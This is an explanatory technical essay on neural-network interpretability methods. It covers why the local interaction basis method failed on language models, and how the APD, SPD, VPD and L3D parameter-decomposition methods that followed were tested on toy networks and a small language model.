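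According to a reply in the same discussion, evaluating gradients along a path from a baseline gave "qualitatively similar results". This is a sensible check, because gradients along the path should detect a connection that the gradient at the endpoint misses. As the higher score rises from 0 to 10, its weight goes from 0.5 to 0.99995, so the average derivative is about 0.05, more than a thousand times the derivative at the end. The LIB paper gives no numbers for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how similar the results were.

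According to the same reply, two nodes connected only through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, although that bit may be important. In the example, the bit would specify which of the two tokens to attend to.

Softmax saturation is unlikely to be the main problem, because the graph for GPT2-small was also dense across the MLP, which contains no softmax. Missing gradients should also remove edges from a graph, but LIB's graph had too many. Missing gradients could still inflate the ablation count by making an important edge look weak. That might have affected the numbers for attention, but it would not explain why most of the directions had no clear meaning.

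### Was there too little text?

The small sample of Jacobians for GPT2-small is a particular problem for rare features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear only about five times in that sample, compared with about 500 times in the text the team used for PCA, so LIB would have very little information about how later layers use the feature.

Noise also matters more for directions further down LIB's ranking. Neighbouring directions there may have almost equal singular values, so a small error in M can mix them. LIB feature 105, which partly tracked names, might have been clearer with a better estimate of M.

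But more text would solve only part of the problem. M is an average over all inputs, so a feature's contribution to it depends on how often the feature is active. A larger sample would make LIB's estimate of that average more accurate, but rare features would still count for little in it.

TinyStories-1M is the best available test of whether a lack of text caused the failure, because it had much more text and fewer dimensions than GPT2-small. LIB found somewhat sparser interactions than PCA on TinyStories-1M, but Bushnaq and colleagues still report no modules or interpretable features. A lack of text may therefore explain why LIB did worse on GPT2-small than on TinyStories-1M, but probably not why it fell short on both.

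### Can one set of axes suit every input?

LIB's singular vectors are known to be the best axes only for a single input, and using one set for the whole dataset can fail even with two features in two dimensions. Suppose that on half of the inputs, the next layer doubles the first coordinate and copies the second. On the other half, it turns the coordinates by 45 degrees before doing the same. Each half needs only two edges if the axes are chosen for that half. LIB averages the two cases, and the singular vectors of the result lie at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the axes that suit each half. With these axes, both outputs depend on both features on every input, so the graph has all four possible edges.

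In the example with three features, superposition causes the same kind of failure. When feature 1 is active, w₁ is the Jacobian's only singular vector with a nonzero singular value, so LIB would find the feature exactly if it used only that input. Averaging over the three features destroys this information. Superposition is one reason a single set of axes might fail, but it is not the only one. The addition network has room for all its features, and LIB still had no clear advantage over PCA across that network's MLP.

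What to try next depends on why the method failed. If a network uses a fixed collection of directions and activates only a few at a time, a method that allows more directions than dimensions could find them. If the best axes change gradually from one input to the next, no fixed collection will work. To see which is closer to the truth, one could compute the singular vectors separately for many inputs and check whether they cluster. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report such a test.

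### Are the interactions dense in any basis?

The last and most pessimistic explanation is that language models may have dense interactions, in which case allowing for superposition would not help. The best evidence against this comes from *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues looked for sparse interactions among overcomplete features.

They used three Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. The autoencoders on either side of an MLP each had 32 or 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, but kept only the 32 strongest on each token. At most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of features can therefore interact on any one token. The training objective was

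reconstruction error at the input + reconstruction error at the output + (λ/32²) · Σ |J_ij|

where J_ij is the derivative of output feature *i* with respect to input feature *j*. The last term penalises strong connections, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary sparse autoencoders, which served as the baseline.

Ignoring inactive features also makes the method practical. A full Jacobian for a batch of 1,000 tokens, with 32,000 features on each side, would have about a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues needed only the 1,024 entries per token for active features and derived a formula for computing them directly. Training a pair of these autoencoders on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, only slightly longer than training two ordinary autoencoders at 33 minutes each.

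The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives, even among the 1,024 pairs that could interact. For Pythia-410m, the best compromise was a λ of about 0.5, which made the connections much sparser while harming the model's predictions only slightly more than ordinary autoencoders did. The features also received similar automated interpretability scores. At higher values of λ, quality fell, almost entirely in the output autoencoder.

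The penalty shrank the derivatives slightly, but most of its effect was to make them sparser. Their sum can fall in either way. Suppose four derivatives all equal 1, so their sum is 4. Halving all of them reduces the sum to 2, but so does keeping one at 1 and reducing the others to ⅓. Only the second change makes the connections sparser, and it leaves the largest derivative as it was. Farnik and colleagues therefore separated the two effects by comparing measures that depend on all the derivatives with measures that depend mostly on the largest.

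The trained model had sparser connections than a model with random weights, even with ordinary autoencoders, and the penalty also helped the trained model more.

A connection with a derivative near zero might still matter if the input feature changed a lot, so Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input features, whose median value was 2.5, and measured the effect on the output features. The derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of input and output features. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% had a linear relationship, 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear above it, and 2% fit neither description. Most failed predictions occurred near such a threshold, where the derivative was close to zero but the output changed a lot. Derivatives therefore seem to miss little across these MLPs, at least when one feature changes at a time.

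Their data also bear on whether one fixed description can suit many inputs. For connected pairs of features, they report how much the derivative varied between occurrences. The average standard deviation was about 30% of the derivative's average size in the layers they examined in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and 46% in the one layer from Pythia-410m. So the same two features tend to interact with roughly similar strength whenever both are active. This suggests that the Jacobians of an MLP change between inputs largely because different features are active, a problem that overcomplete features can solve. The estimate is rough because half of the pairs occurred together no more than two to six times, depending on the model.

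One strong connection in Pythia-410m links an input feature and an output feature that are both active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the apostrophe and "t" that complete a negative contraction. The derivative between the two features is about 0.39 in the strongest examples. Farnik and colleagues found that such pairs were generally interpretable, but left a careful study of what the connections mean to later work.

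These results make it unlikely that interactions across MLPs are dense in every basis, but they do not provide the graph that LIB was meant to produce. Farnik and colleagues' method gives a small set of connections for each token, and the set changes with the active features, whereas LIB's edge counts apply to the whole dataset. A graph that covered all inputs would have to include every pair of features that ever interacts, and the number of pairs could be very large when each side has tens of thousands of features. Their main measure of sparsity also differs from LIB's, since they counted derivatives above a threshold instead of removing edges.

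The method handles only one MLP at a time and has not been extended to attention. In GPT2-small, the attention edges were also dense, and they depend on interactions between tokens, which an MLP does not have. So attention may have dense interactions in any basis.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Even with the correct features, some connections between them may be meaningless. In the example with three features, the weight from feature 2 to the first output is −½ only because the two directions overlap. All nine weights between features and outputs are nonzero, but only three are useful. The other six have no effect when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns their negative contributions into zero.

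Researchers call such unwanted connections interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. The weights are the natural place to look for such a description, but superposition makes them hard to read directly. Methods that consider only active features, such as Jacobian sparse autoencoders, avoid much of this interference, but their descriptions depend on the context.

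Whether a language model has sparse interactions therefore depends partly on whether one counts all the nonzero weights between its true features or only those involved in a single computation. The interactions could be dense overall even if each computation involved only a few of them.

### Can weights be degenerate when activations are overcomplete?

Superposition may also conflict with the theory behind LIB, which looks for unused freedom in a network's parameters. If a layer has so many features that they have to share dimensions, one might expect it to have no freedom left. Another commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post saw no logical contradiction between degenerate weights and overcomplete activations, but thought having both would require a "quite special (and potentially fragile)" relationship to the data. Several of the LIB researchers later argued that weights can't hold an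 overcomplete set of mechanisms, even if activations hold an overcomplete set of features.

The example with three features shows how both can be true. The first neuron has weights (1, 0), but (1, *t*) would work equally well for any *t* between about −0.58 and 0.58. The neuron would still output *s* when feature 1 is active, and its input would still be zero or negative when feature 2 or 3 is active. The other two neurons have the same freedom. The layer has more features than dimensions, yet three of the six degrees of freedom in its weights do not affect the output.

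As the commenter suggested, the weights are degenerate only because the data never combine the features. If features 1 and 2 were both active with value *s*, the first neuron's output would be *s*(½ + 0.87*t*) for most of that range, so changing *t* would change the result.

LIB cannot find this degeneracy. Whenever the first neuron is on, the activations lie along w₁, so a weight change at right angles to w₁ has no effect. But over the whole dataset, the activations and gradients each span both dimensions, so LIB has no direction to discard. The companion paper's derivation loses the same information when it averages activations and gradients separately, because the degeneracy depends on which activations occur while a particular neuron is on.

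## What did the researchers change when they moved to parameter decomposition?

LIB rewrote a network's activations along new axes and changed the weights only to match. In January 2025, eight months after the LIB paper, four of its authors and Lee Sharkey, who is known for early work on sparse autoencoders, published a method that splits up the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) calls this method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

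Sharkey explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that Apollo Research later chose to focus on evaluating AI models, which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq then joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, and published APD's successor there in June 2025.

### Which lessons did the researchers state?

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview by Filan, Sharkey says APD grew out of his increasing doubts about sparse autoencoders and Bushnaq's search for a theoretical foundation for taking networks apart. Sharkey had also worked with other researchers on decomposing attention. They made progress by adding sparse autoencoders and similar models in different places, but Sharkey found this unsatisfying and wanted one method that would work on any architecture. He does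 not describe APD as a response to LIB's failure on language models, and the APD paper does not cite LIB.

Researchers stated two lessons that bear on LIB. First, Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition caused it to fail on language models. Second, researchers at Apollo argued in January 2025 that studying each layer's activations in isolation cannot reveal a network's features, because the activations contain structure that the network never uses.

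For example, suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the weighted sum that gives x². The nine directions in activation space perpendicular to the one that gives x² don't affect later layers, but the activations alone don't reveal which direction matters. Or suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will tend to learn one feature per combination, because then only one is active at a time. Separate features for colour and shape would match the network's computation better, but two would be active at a time.

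This argument does not explain why LIB failed. LIB chooses directions by their effect on the next layer, and the researchers counted joint PCA of activations and gradients among the methods that use more of the network's structure. In the x² example, LIB would find the right direction because it is the only one with a nonzero singular value.

LIB does fail on a larger version of the example. The researchers imagined 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each function, and write the results into a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. At most 10,000 directions among the neurons can affect that output, so LIB would keep at most 10,000 directions for 80,000 functions. So using information about later layers is not enough if the method also requires an ordinary basis.

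Critics of the argument said that a feature can be useful even at the wrong level of detail. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects on later layers to recover the effect of "red". The researchers replied that one could defend raw neurons in the same way, since neurons describe the activations exactly and the purpose of a decomposition is to work out how to regroup them. This reply is good if the goal is to recover the network's own computation, but weaker if the goal is to learn which human concepts a layer represents, because "red square" means something to a person and a raw neuron often doesn't.

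Another suggestion was to change a feature's value and see whether the output changes as expected. This can show that a direction has an effect, but a direction close to the true feature would have nearly the same effect. A further objection, which also applies to weights, is that someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The researchers accepted they had not proved that activation methods must fail.

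### How APD splits up the weights

APD starts by writing all of a network's weights as one long list, θ. A network with a million weights is then a point in a space with a million dimensions, called parameter space. APD looks for other lists of the same length, P₁ to P_C, called parameter components. Each should contain the machinery for one step of the network's algorithm. Braun and colleagues call this machinery a mechanism, and it can involve many neurons and several layers.

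The components have to meet three requirements. The first is faithfulness, which means that they add up to the original weights:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The second is minimality: on any one input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output. To find out which ones, APD runs the original network and computes an attribution for each component:

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) · P_c,i )² )

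Here *i* runs over the weights and *o* over the network's *d* outputs. The inner sum estimates how much removing component *c* would change output *o*. For example, a network with a single weight of 5 computes 5*x*, and the weight can be split into components of 3 and 2. When *x* is 2, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight is 2, so the components get attributions of 6 and 4.

APD then adds up only the *k* components with the highest attributions, runs the network again with the sum as its weights, and trains the components to bring the output closer to the original network's output. In practice, *k* is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

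Making the whole network one component would trivially satisfy these two requirements. The third requirement, simplicity, rules this out by penalising the rank of the matrices in each active component. A rank-one matrix reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction, which is about as simple as a weight matrix can be. Rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient training cannot reduce it directly. APD instead raises each singular value to a power *p* between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. With *p* = ½, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single singular value of 2 gives about 1.4, so the penalty favours matrices with few nonzero singular values.

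Braun and colleagues derive the balance between the last two requirements from the length of the shortest description of what the network does on an input. The shortest description merges pieces that always work together and separates pieces that do not. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and describing its influence takes α bits per rank. With 1,024 components and an α of 8, two rank-one pieces that are always active together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits as separate components, but only 10 + 16 = 26 bits as one. If only one of them is ever active at a time, they take 18 bits per input as separate components and 26 as one.

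LIB was also designed to give a simple description, but it measured simplicity by the number of connections between features. Braun and colleagues still regard dense connections as a problem. They point out that sparse autoencoders find features that are rarely active, which is no reason to expect the connections between them to be sparse. APD is meant to avoid the problem by finding the network's mechanisms directly, instead of finding features first and then connecting them. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey describes this as putting computations first and representations second. For example, a researcher might find different activations for cats in different positions, but the distinction is part of the network's algorithm only if the network uses it.

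### Why superposition is less of a problem for weights

The weights between two layers have far more dimensions than either layer. Elhage and colleagues' toy network represents five features in two dimensions, so its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns. Each column is the direction of one feature, and five directions in a plane are an overcomplete set.

Each column of W can be made into a separate component, a two-by-five matrix that keeps that column and has zeros everywhere else. The five components add up to W. Each has rank one and is needed only when the matching feature is active. No two have a nonzero entry in the same place, so they are orthogonal in the ten-dimensional space of W's entries. The mechanisms are therefore not overcomplete, even though the features are. A singular value decomposition of W could not find these components, because W has rank two and would split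 into only two parts.

Braun and colleagues expect something similar in general. They argue that a network cannot implement more mechanisms than it has parameters, citing theoretical work by Bushnaq and Jake Mendel on fitting many small circuits into one network. This limit is much higher than the number of directions in an ordinary basis, which is 768 for a layer as wide as GPT2-small's residual stream. A matrix between two such layers has 589,824 weights.

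If a network cannot have more mechanisms than weights, it is also reasonable to require that the components add up to the original weights, because this faithfulness requirement does not rule out superposition. Sparse autoencoders have no comparable constraint, so larger ones can keep dividing features into finer features, a problem called feature splitting.

Parameter decomposition assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space, an assumption Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. It holds approximately in their toy networks and in current theories of computation in superposition, but they regard it as an open empirical question for real networks.

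### One input at a time

APD estimates which components the network does not need for each input separately, whereas LIB averages over the whole dataset. This could reveal the kind of freedom in the weights that LIB missed in the earlier example with three features in two dimensions.

Braun and colleagues describe APD's components as directions in parameter space that are degenerate on a subset of the data, and they say that research on degeneracy directly inspired their work. They do not present the move to parameter decomposition as a correction to LIB. That interpretation is an inference, but it fits LIB's own origins in the study of degeneracy.

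A drawback of the change is that APD can separate mechanisms only if some of them are inactive on some inputs. Sharkey told Filan that in networks trained on modular addition, every mechanism may be active on every input, in which case APD would return the original network undivided. Sharkey was willing to accept this because such networks are unusual and the real target is language models. But LIB does not require features to be inactive, and both LIB and PCA recovered many single-frequency directions in the addition network. APD might therefore do worse than either of them on this task.

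### Three tests with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks for which they believed they knew the right decomposition.

The first was the toy model of superposition, in one version with five features in two dimensions and another with 40 features in ten. APD found a component for every column of the weight matrix. The average cosine between the columns and their best matches was 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means identical directions. However, the components were too short, averaging 89% and 94% of the original lengths. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty conflicted with the need to reproduce the output.

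The second network received 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection carried x to the output, but the network had only 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. It spread each function over several neurons, and each neuron contributed to several functions. APD had 130 components, because some always fall out of use during training. It found components that each computed the function for one input, using roughly the same neurons as the original network.

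To check whether the components were separate, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but removing those components caused large errors. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input, so removing them increased the error more when that second input was active.

For the third test, the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two successive layers and gave APD 200 components. APD again found components that each implemented a single function, using neurons in both layers. LIB could not have done this, since each of its features belongs to one layer. But the results were less clean than with a single layer, with more components mixing two functions.

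Braun and colleagues could not establish how far the second and third networks relied on sparse inputs. These networks may therefore not be examples of superposition, so the researchers used the separate name "compressed computation".

The researchers also needed to know the right answers to choose the settings. Sharkey told Filan that they searched for values of *k* that gave the mechanisms they expected. The LIB team had done something similar when it tuned its module finder on the addition network. The tests therefore show that good decompositions exist and that APD can reach them, but they don't show that someone studying an unfamiliar network would know when APD had succeeded.

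Filan also worried that the tests seemed to be more about how networks represent separate inputs than about the steps of an algorithm. Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable and said that networks with several computational steps and a known answer were harder to build. The team designed one by hand, but it caused so much trouble for the gradient attributions that they moved it to an appendix.

### Too expensive and too sensitive

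Every APD component is as large as the original network, so decomposing a network with a million weights into 1,000 components takes a billion numbers. In the worst case, the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, and decomposing the same network would take on the order of a trillion.

The attributions add to the compute required because they take a separate backward pass for each of the network's outputs. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues suggest that using random combinations of the outputs could reduce this to a single pass. LIB used a similar shortcut for its Jacobians.

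APD was also sensitive to its settings, especially in small networks. For the network with five features in two dimensions, the researchers had to compute the attributions from the sum of the components instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. They also expected saturated softmaxes in attention to make the gradients misleading, a concern which a commenter had raised about LIB too.

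A deeper problem is that a few components can reproduce the network's output without describing how the network works. Suppose we take 99 unrelated networks, each an expert on one kind of input, and add a hundredth component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. The components add up to the original network, and any input needs only one of them, but studying the experts would not show us how the original network works.

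To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that removing any combination of the inactive components, wholly or partly, leave the output unchanged. The experts fail this test. Halving all the others while P₁ is active gives the weights ½P₁ + ½θ, the average of two unrelated networks, which will usually compute nothing useful. Testing every combination is impossible, so APD used gradient attributions instead.

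### What stochastic parameter decomposition replaced

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces the next method, SPD, which replaces that substitute with random tests. SPD changes three parts of APD.

SPD starts with much smaller pieces than APD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, and it can use more of them than the matrix has dimensions. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers to store, while a full copy takes 589,824, and an APD component includes a full copy of every matrix in the network. Since every subcomponent is already as simple as possible, SPD needs no simplicity penalty, which removes one setting and a likely cause of the shrinkage.

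The second change is in how SPD determines which subcomponents matter. For each subcomponent, a tiny neural network learns to predict its causal importance, *g*, on the current input. This network receives only how strongly the activations point along the direction that the subcomponent reads. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent completely would not affect the output, and an importance of 1 means that reducing it at all would.

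SPD then tests these predictions. It multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present, while one with importance 0.95 loses at most 5%. Training pushes the network with these randomly reduced subcomponents to give the same output as the original. If SPD wrongly treats a necessary subcomponent as unimportant, some of the random draws will remove most of it and the output will be wrong. A separate penalty on *g* prevents the opposite mistake of calling everything important.

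This leads to the third change, which is that researchers no longer have to choose *k*, because the number of important subcomponents can vary by input. Almost all subcomponents also keep receiving training signals, whereas in APD only the selected ones did, so SPD can correct a bad early choice more easily. Researchers still have to set the strength of the importance penalty, but Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD much less sensitive to this setting than APD was to *k*.

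### Better results, and a correction

On the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 1.000 in both versions. The average lengths were 99% and 101% of the originals, so the shrinkage was almost gone. The results also held across random seeds, and SPD needed less tuning.

In a new test for feature splitting, the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the toy network. The network uses this matrix for every input, so there is no reason to divide it by feature. With five features and two dimensions, a correct decomposition has five subcomponents for the feature directions and two for the identity matrix, because a rank-two matrix needs two rank-one pieces. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used only the expected number, and it also succeeded with 40 features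 and ten dimensions. APD failed on this network. Sharkey had proposed the same test to Filan, saying it would depend more on computational steps than on representations.

SPD and APD gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both methods divided the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also divided the outgoing weights into about 100 parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents in them, many of which were active together even when only one input was nonzero. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the outgoing weights are a single mechanism of rank 50 and that APD was wrong to split them, probably because *k* was badly chosen.

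This correction weakens the earlier evidence for APD, because the researchers had been unsure of the right answer for the outgoing weights and APD's wrong answer had looked convincing. SPD can make a similar mistake when the importance penalty is too strong, because it also splits the outgoing weights into about one part per function. But the network with the reduced subcomponents then no longer reproduces the original output well, which gives researchers a warning sign even when they don't know the right answer.

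SPD also worked on a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, while APD had struggled with more than two layers. The results for the multilayer networks still varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents used the neurons slightly more strongly than the original network did, and the researchers did not understand why.

SPD is simple partly because it postpones a difficult step, grouping subcomponents into mechanisms. A mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers now consists of many subcomponents. In the toy networks, the researchers could group these using what they knew about the task. An unfamiliar network would need an automatic method, which the SPD paper leaves to future work. Each importance prediction uses only the activations that reach its own subcomponent, and might also need information from elsewhere in the network.

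### A second route through the gradients

Two months before SPD, Bushnaq and Sharkey tried another approach with Brianna Chrisman, an independent researcher. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) starts from the same idea about degeneracy. If many changes to a network's weights have no effect on the dataset as a whole, even more should have no effect on any small part of it.

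Their method, L3D, decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, it picks another input at random and measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. It then computes how a small change to each weight would alter this distance, which gives a gradient with one number per weight. L3D learns a set of directions in parameter space such that it can approximate the gradient for any input by scaling and adding a few of them.

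L3D is in some ways the closest of these methods to LIB. Both collect derivatives over many inputs and look for directions that explain them. But L3D's directions don't have to be perpendicular, and it uses only a few of them for each input. This sparse decomposition could recover the three features that LIB's averaging lost in the earlier example.

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction for each feature, almost exactly parallel to the original. It reconstructed the gradients with an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active at once. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the output for the matching feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off.

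L3D's directions do not have to add up to the original weights, so it lacks the constraint that protects APD and SPD from feature splitting. L3D also relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of small weight changes. Chrisman and colleagues found that switching off a computation was less straightforward in networks where the effect of a weight change depends more on its size. SPD avoids this limitation by removing parts of the network during training.

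### What remained of LIB

Unlike LIB, which calculates its basis directly, APD, SPD and L3D learn their components by gradient descent, and the result can depend on the settings and the random starting point.

| Part of LIB | In parameter decomposition |
|---|---|
| Degeneracy as the starting point | Kept, but for each input instead of the whole dataset |
| A simple description as the goal | Kept, with fewer and simpler active parts in place of fewer connections |
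| Information about later computation | Kept, and extended from the next layer to the final output |
| Gradients as the measure of influence | Kept in APD and L3D, dropped in SPD |
| An ordinary basis for each layer | Dropped |
| Directions chosen by an average over all inputs | Dropped |
| A graph of interactions between features | Dropped |
| Direct calculation without training | Dropped |

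## Has parameter decomposition found the structure in language models that the basis missed?

Parameter decomposition has partly found the structure that LIB missed. In May 2026, Goodfire published a method that splits the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 parts, of which only about 200 are needed at each position in a text. Many of the parts have a recognisable role. LIB gave nothing comparable for a language model. But LIB was meant to give a short list of connections that holds for all inputs, and the new method doesn't provide one. Its parts also stop reproducing the model's behaviour when an optimiser searches hard enough for a way to break them.

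Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, because the abbreviation APD was taken.

### Two sentences in GPT2-small

VPD's predecessor SPD, which tests parts of the weights by removing random amounts of them, had been applied to GPT2-small only in a very narrow experiment. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, first adapted SPD to transformers with a toy network. The network reads a sequence in which a special token appears at a random position and again at the end, and it has to predict the token that followed the first appearance. Attention in the first layer gives each position information about the token before it, and attention in the second layer uses that information to find the token that followed the special token's first appearance. SPD found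 this circuit, with a single subcomponent in every matrix except the one that copies the answer, which needed 11 to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

They then decomposed GPT2-small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and one that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing them in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on its recall of other facts.

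With so little text, however, most of the weights are unused. Christensen and Smith found that training could use them to build a new, shorter mechanism, usually in the last layer, instead of isolating the model's own. To counter this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that a new mechanism could not rely on the other layers being replaced too. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the experiment as covering a single layer of GPT2-small, although the original paper refers to several. Either way, finding 96 parts for two sentences is little evidence of how many the model needs for ordinary text.

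### Removing the worst possible combination

Removing parts at random can miss serious errors because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose a method labels 10,000 parts as unneeded, but half of them add 0.01 to some output and the other half subtract 0.01. Removing each part with probability 1/2 typically shifts the output by about 0.5, while removing only the parts that subtract raises it by 50.

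VPD therefore trains against an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts how much of each unneeded part to remove to change the model's output as much as possible. The output has to stay stable even under these removals. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models with random removals alone, an adversary could find combinations of removals that made the output worse than random.

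Researchers use such a strict test so that they can combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's output on text A and another set explains its output on text B. If the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, the two sets together should still explain the output on both texts, and researchers could gradually build up an account of the whole model.

But an unrestricted adversary would be too strict, because the 10,000 small contributions could be harmless noise from circuits that share the same neurons, and a good decomposition need not account for such noise. For its evaluations, the team therefore makes the adversary use the same removals on a batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic flaws instead of fitting the noise in one text.

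VPD also adds a penalty on parts that are needed often. A rank-one part can combine two unrelated functions, and SPD doesn't favor separating them, since one half would be needed whenever the whole was. VPD's penalty grows slightly faster than the number of times a part is needed. A part needed at 1,000 positions in a batch adds 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, to the penalty, while two parts needed at 500 positions each add about 8,970 together. Splitting a part therefore lowers the penalty if its two functions are rarely needed at the same position.

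SPD used a tiny network for each part to decide whether it was needed. VPD instead uses one transformer that reads the activations from every layer and every position, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Researchers don't have to interpret this transformer, because the removals test its predictions. But a list of needed parts doesn't explain why those parts matter for a given text.

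### About 200 parts at a time

The language model, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained themselves, has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP steps, but only 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) are needed at each text position. That is between eight and nine per matrix, compared with the 768 rank-one pieces in an ordinary decomposition of a full-rank matrix.

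The quality of the model's predictions depends on what happens to the parts that VPD considers unneeded:

| What remains in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Needed parts and random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The loss of 2.72 mostly reflects the fact that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights. The loss with only the needed parts, 2.94, is more informative. At that loss, the typical probability for the correct token is about 21% lower than in the original model. The original model reached the same loss after 12% of its training, so much of what it learned later is missing. Leaving in random amounts of the "unneeded" parts lowers the loss to 2.84, so at least some of those parts contribute.

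The increase of 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94, is more than twice the increase allowed in LIB's edge ablation test, but it comes from replacing all 24 matrices at once.

### Do the parts have a meaning?

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how interpretable the parts are. A language model sees several pieces of text on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's parts scored about as well as those of transcoders, a leading alternative, when the team ignored importances below 0.1, but much lower without this cutoff. The team defends the cutoff by noting that it barely affects the model's predictions, raising the loss from 2.94 to 2.95.

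This is a much better test than reading a direction's strongest examples, the main evidence for LIB. But it only checks whether the texts have something in common. The researchers used other experiments to find out what the parts do.

Some of the clearest results concern attention, where LIB's graph was dense and Jacobian sparse autoencoders had not been tried. In the second layer, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent responds to the word "it". Another query-key pair, whose halves are needed at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, directs attention to the most recent tokens. Its weights are spread over several attention heads, so someone studying one head at a time would have seen only fragments of this mechanism. When the team removed the query half of the pair, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply, while removing most other query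 subcomponents had very little effect.

### Are the parts better than those of a transcoder?

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to approximate the MLP's output from the same input. It has many more hidden units than the MLP, but only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also write to several later layers. Both kinds give sparse features, but they replace the model's own weights with new ones.

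Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in their model and compared how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. What counts as one part is debatable, because a transcoder unit both reads from and writes to the residual stream, while VPD needs parts from two matrices to do that, and a cross-layer transcoder unit has several outputs. They therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD did better than both kinds of transcoder by all three counts.

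That comparison favours VPD because its training was closer to what the test measures. VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, and the transcoders to reproduce each MLP's output. When the team trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's lead disappeared. With 16 active units per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

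However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. The team trained some with the original model's activations as input to every layer, and others with activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When the researchers gave the transcoders trained on original activations the inputs with errors instead, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which doesn't help explain what each MLP does. VPD's stability is an advantage, but its training had already included many partly altered versions of the model, so these tests were closer to its training conditions.

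The team also checked for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time (counted slightly differently from the figure above), while transcoders used more units when more were available.

A second check is less convincing. The team looked for parts in one run that each matched two or more parts in a larger run, which would suggest that those parts had split. They found this for 57% of transcoder units but only 2.7% of VPD parts. However, VPD parts from different runs don't resemble each other much, so few of them could have had two matches.

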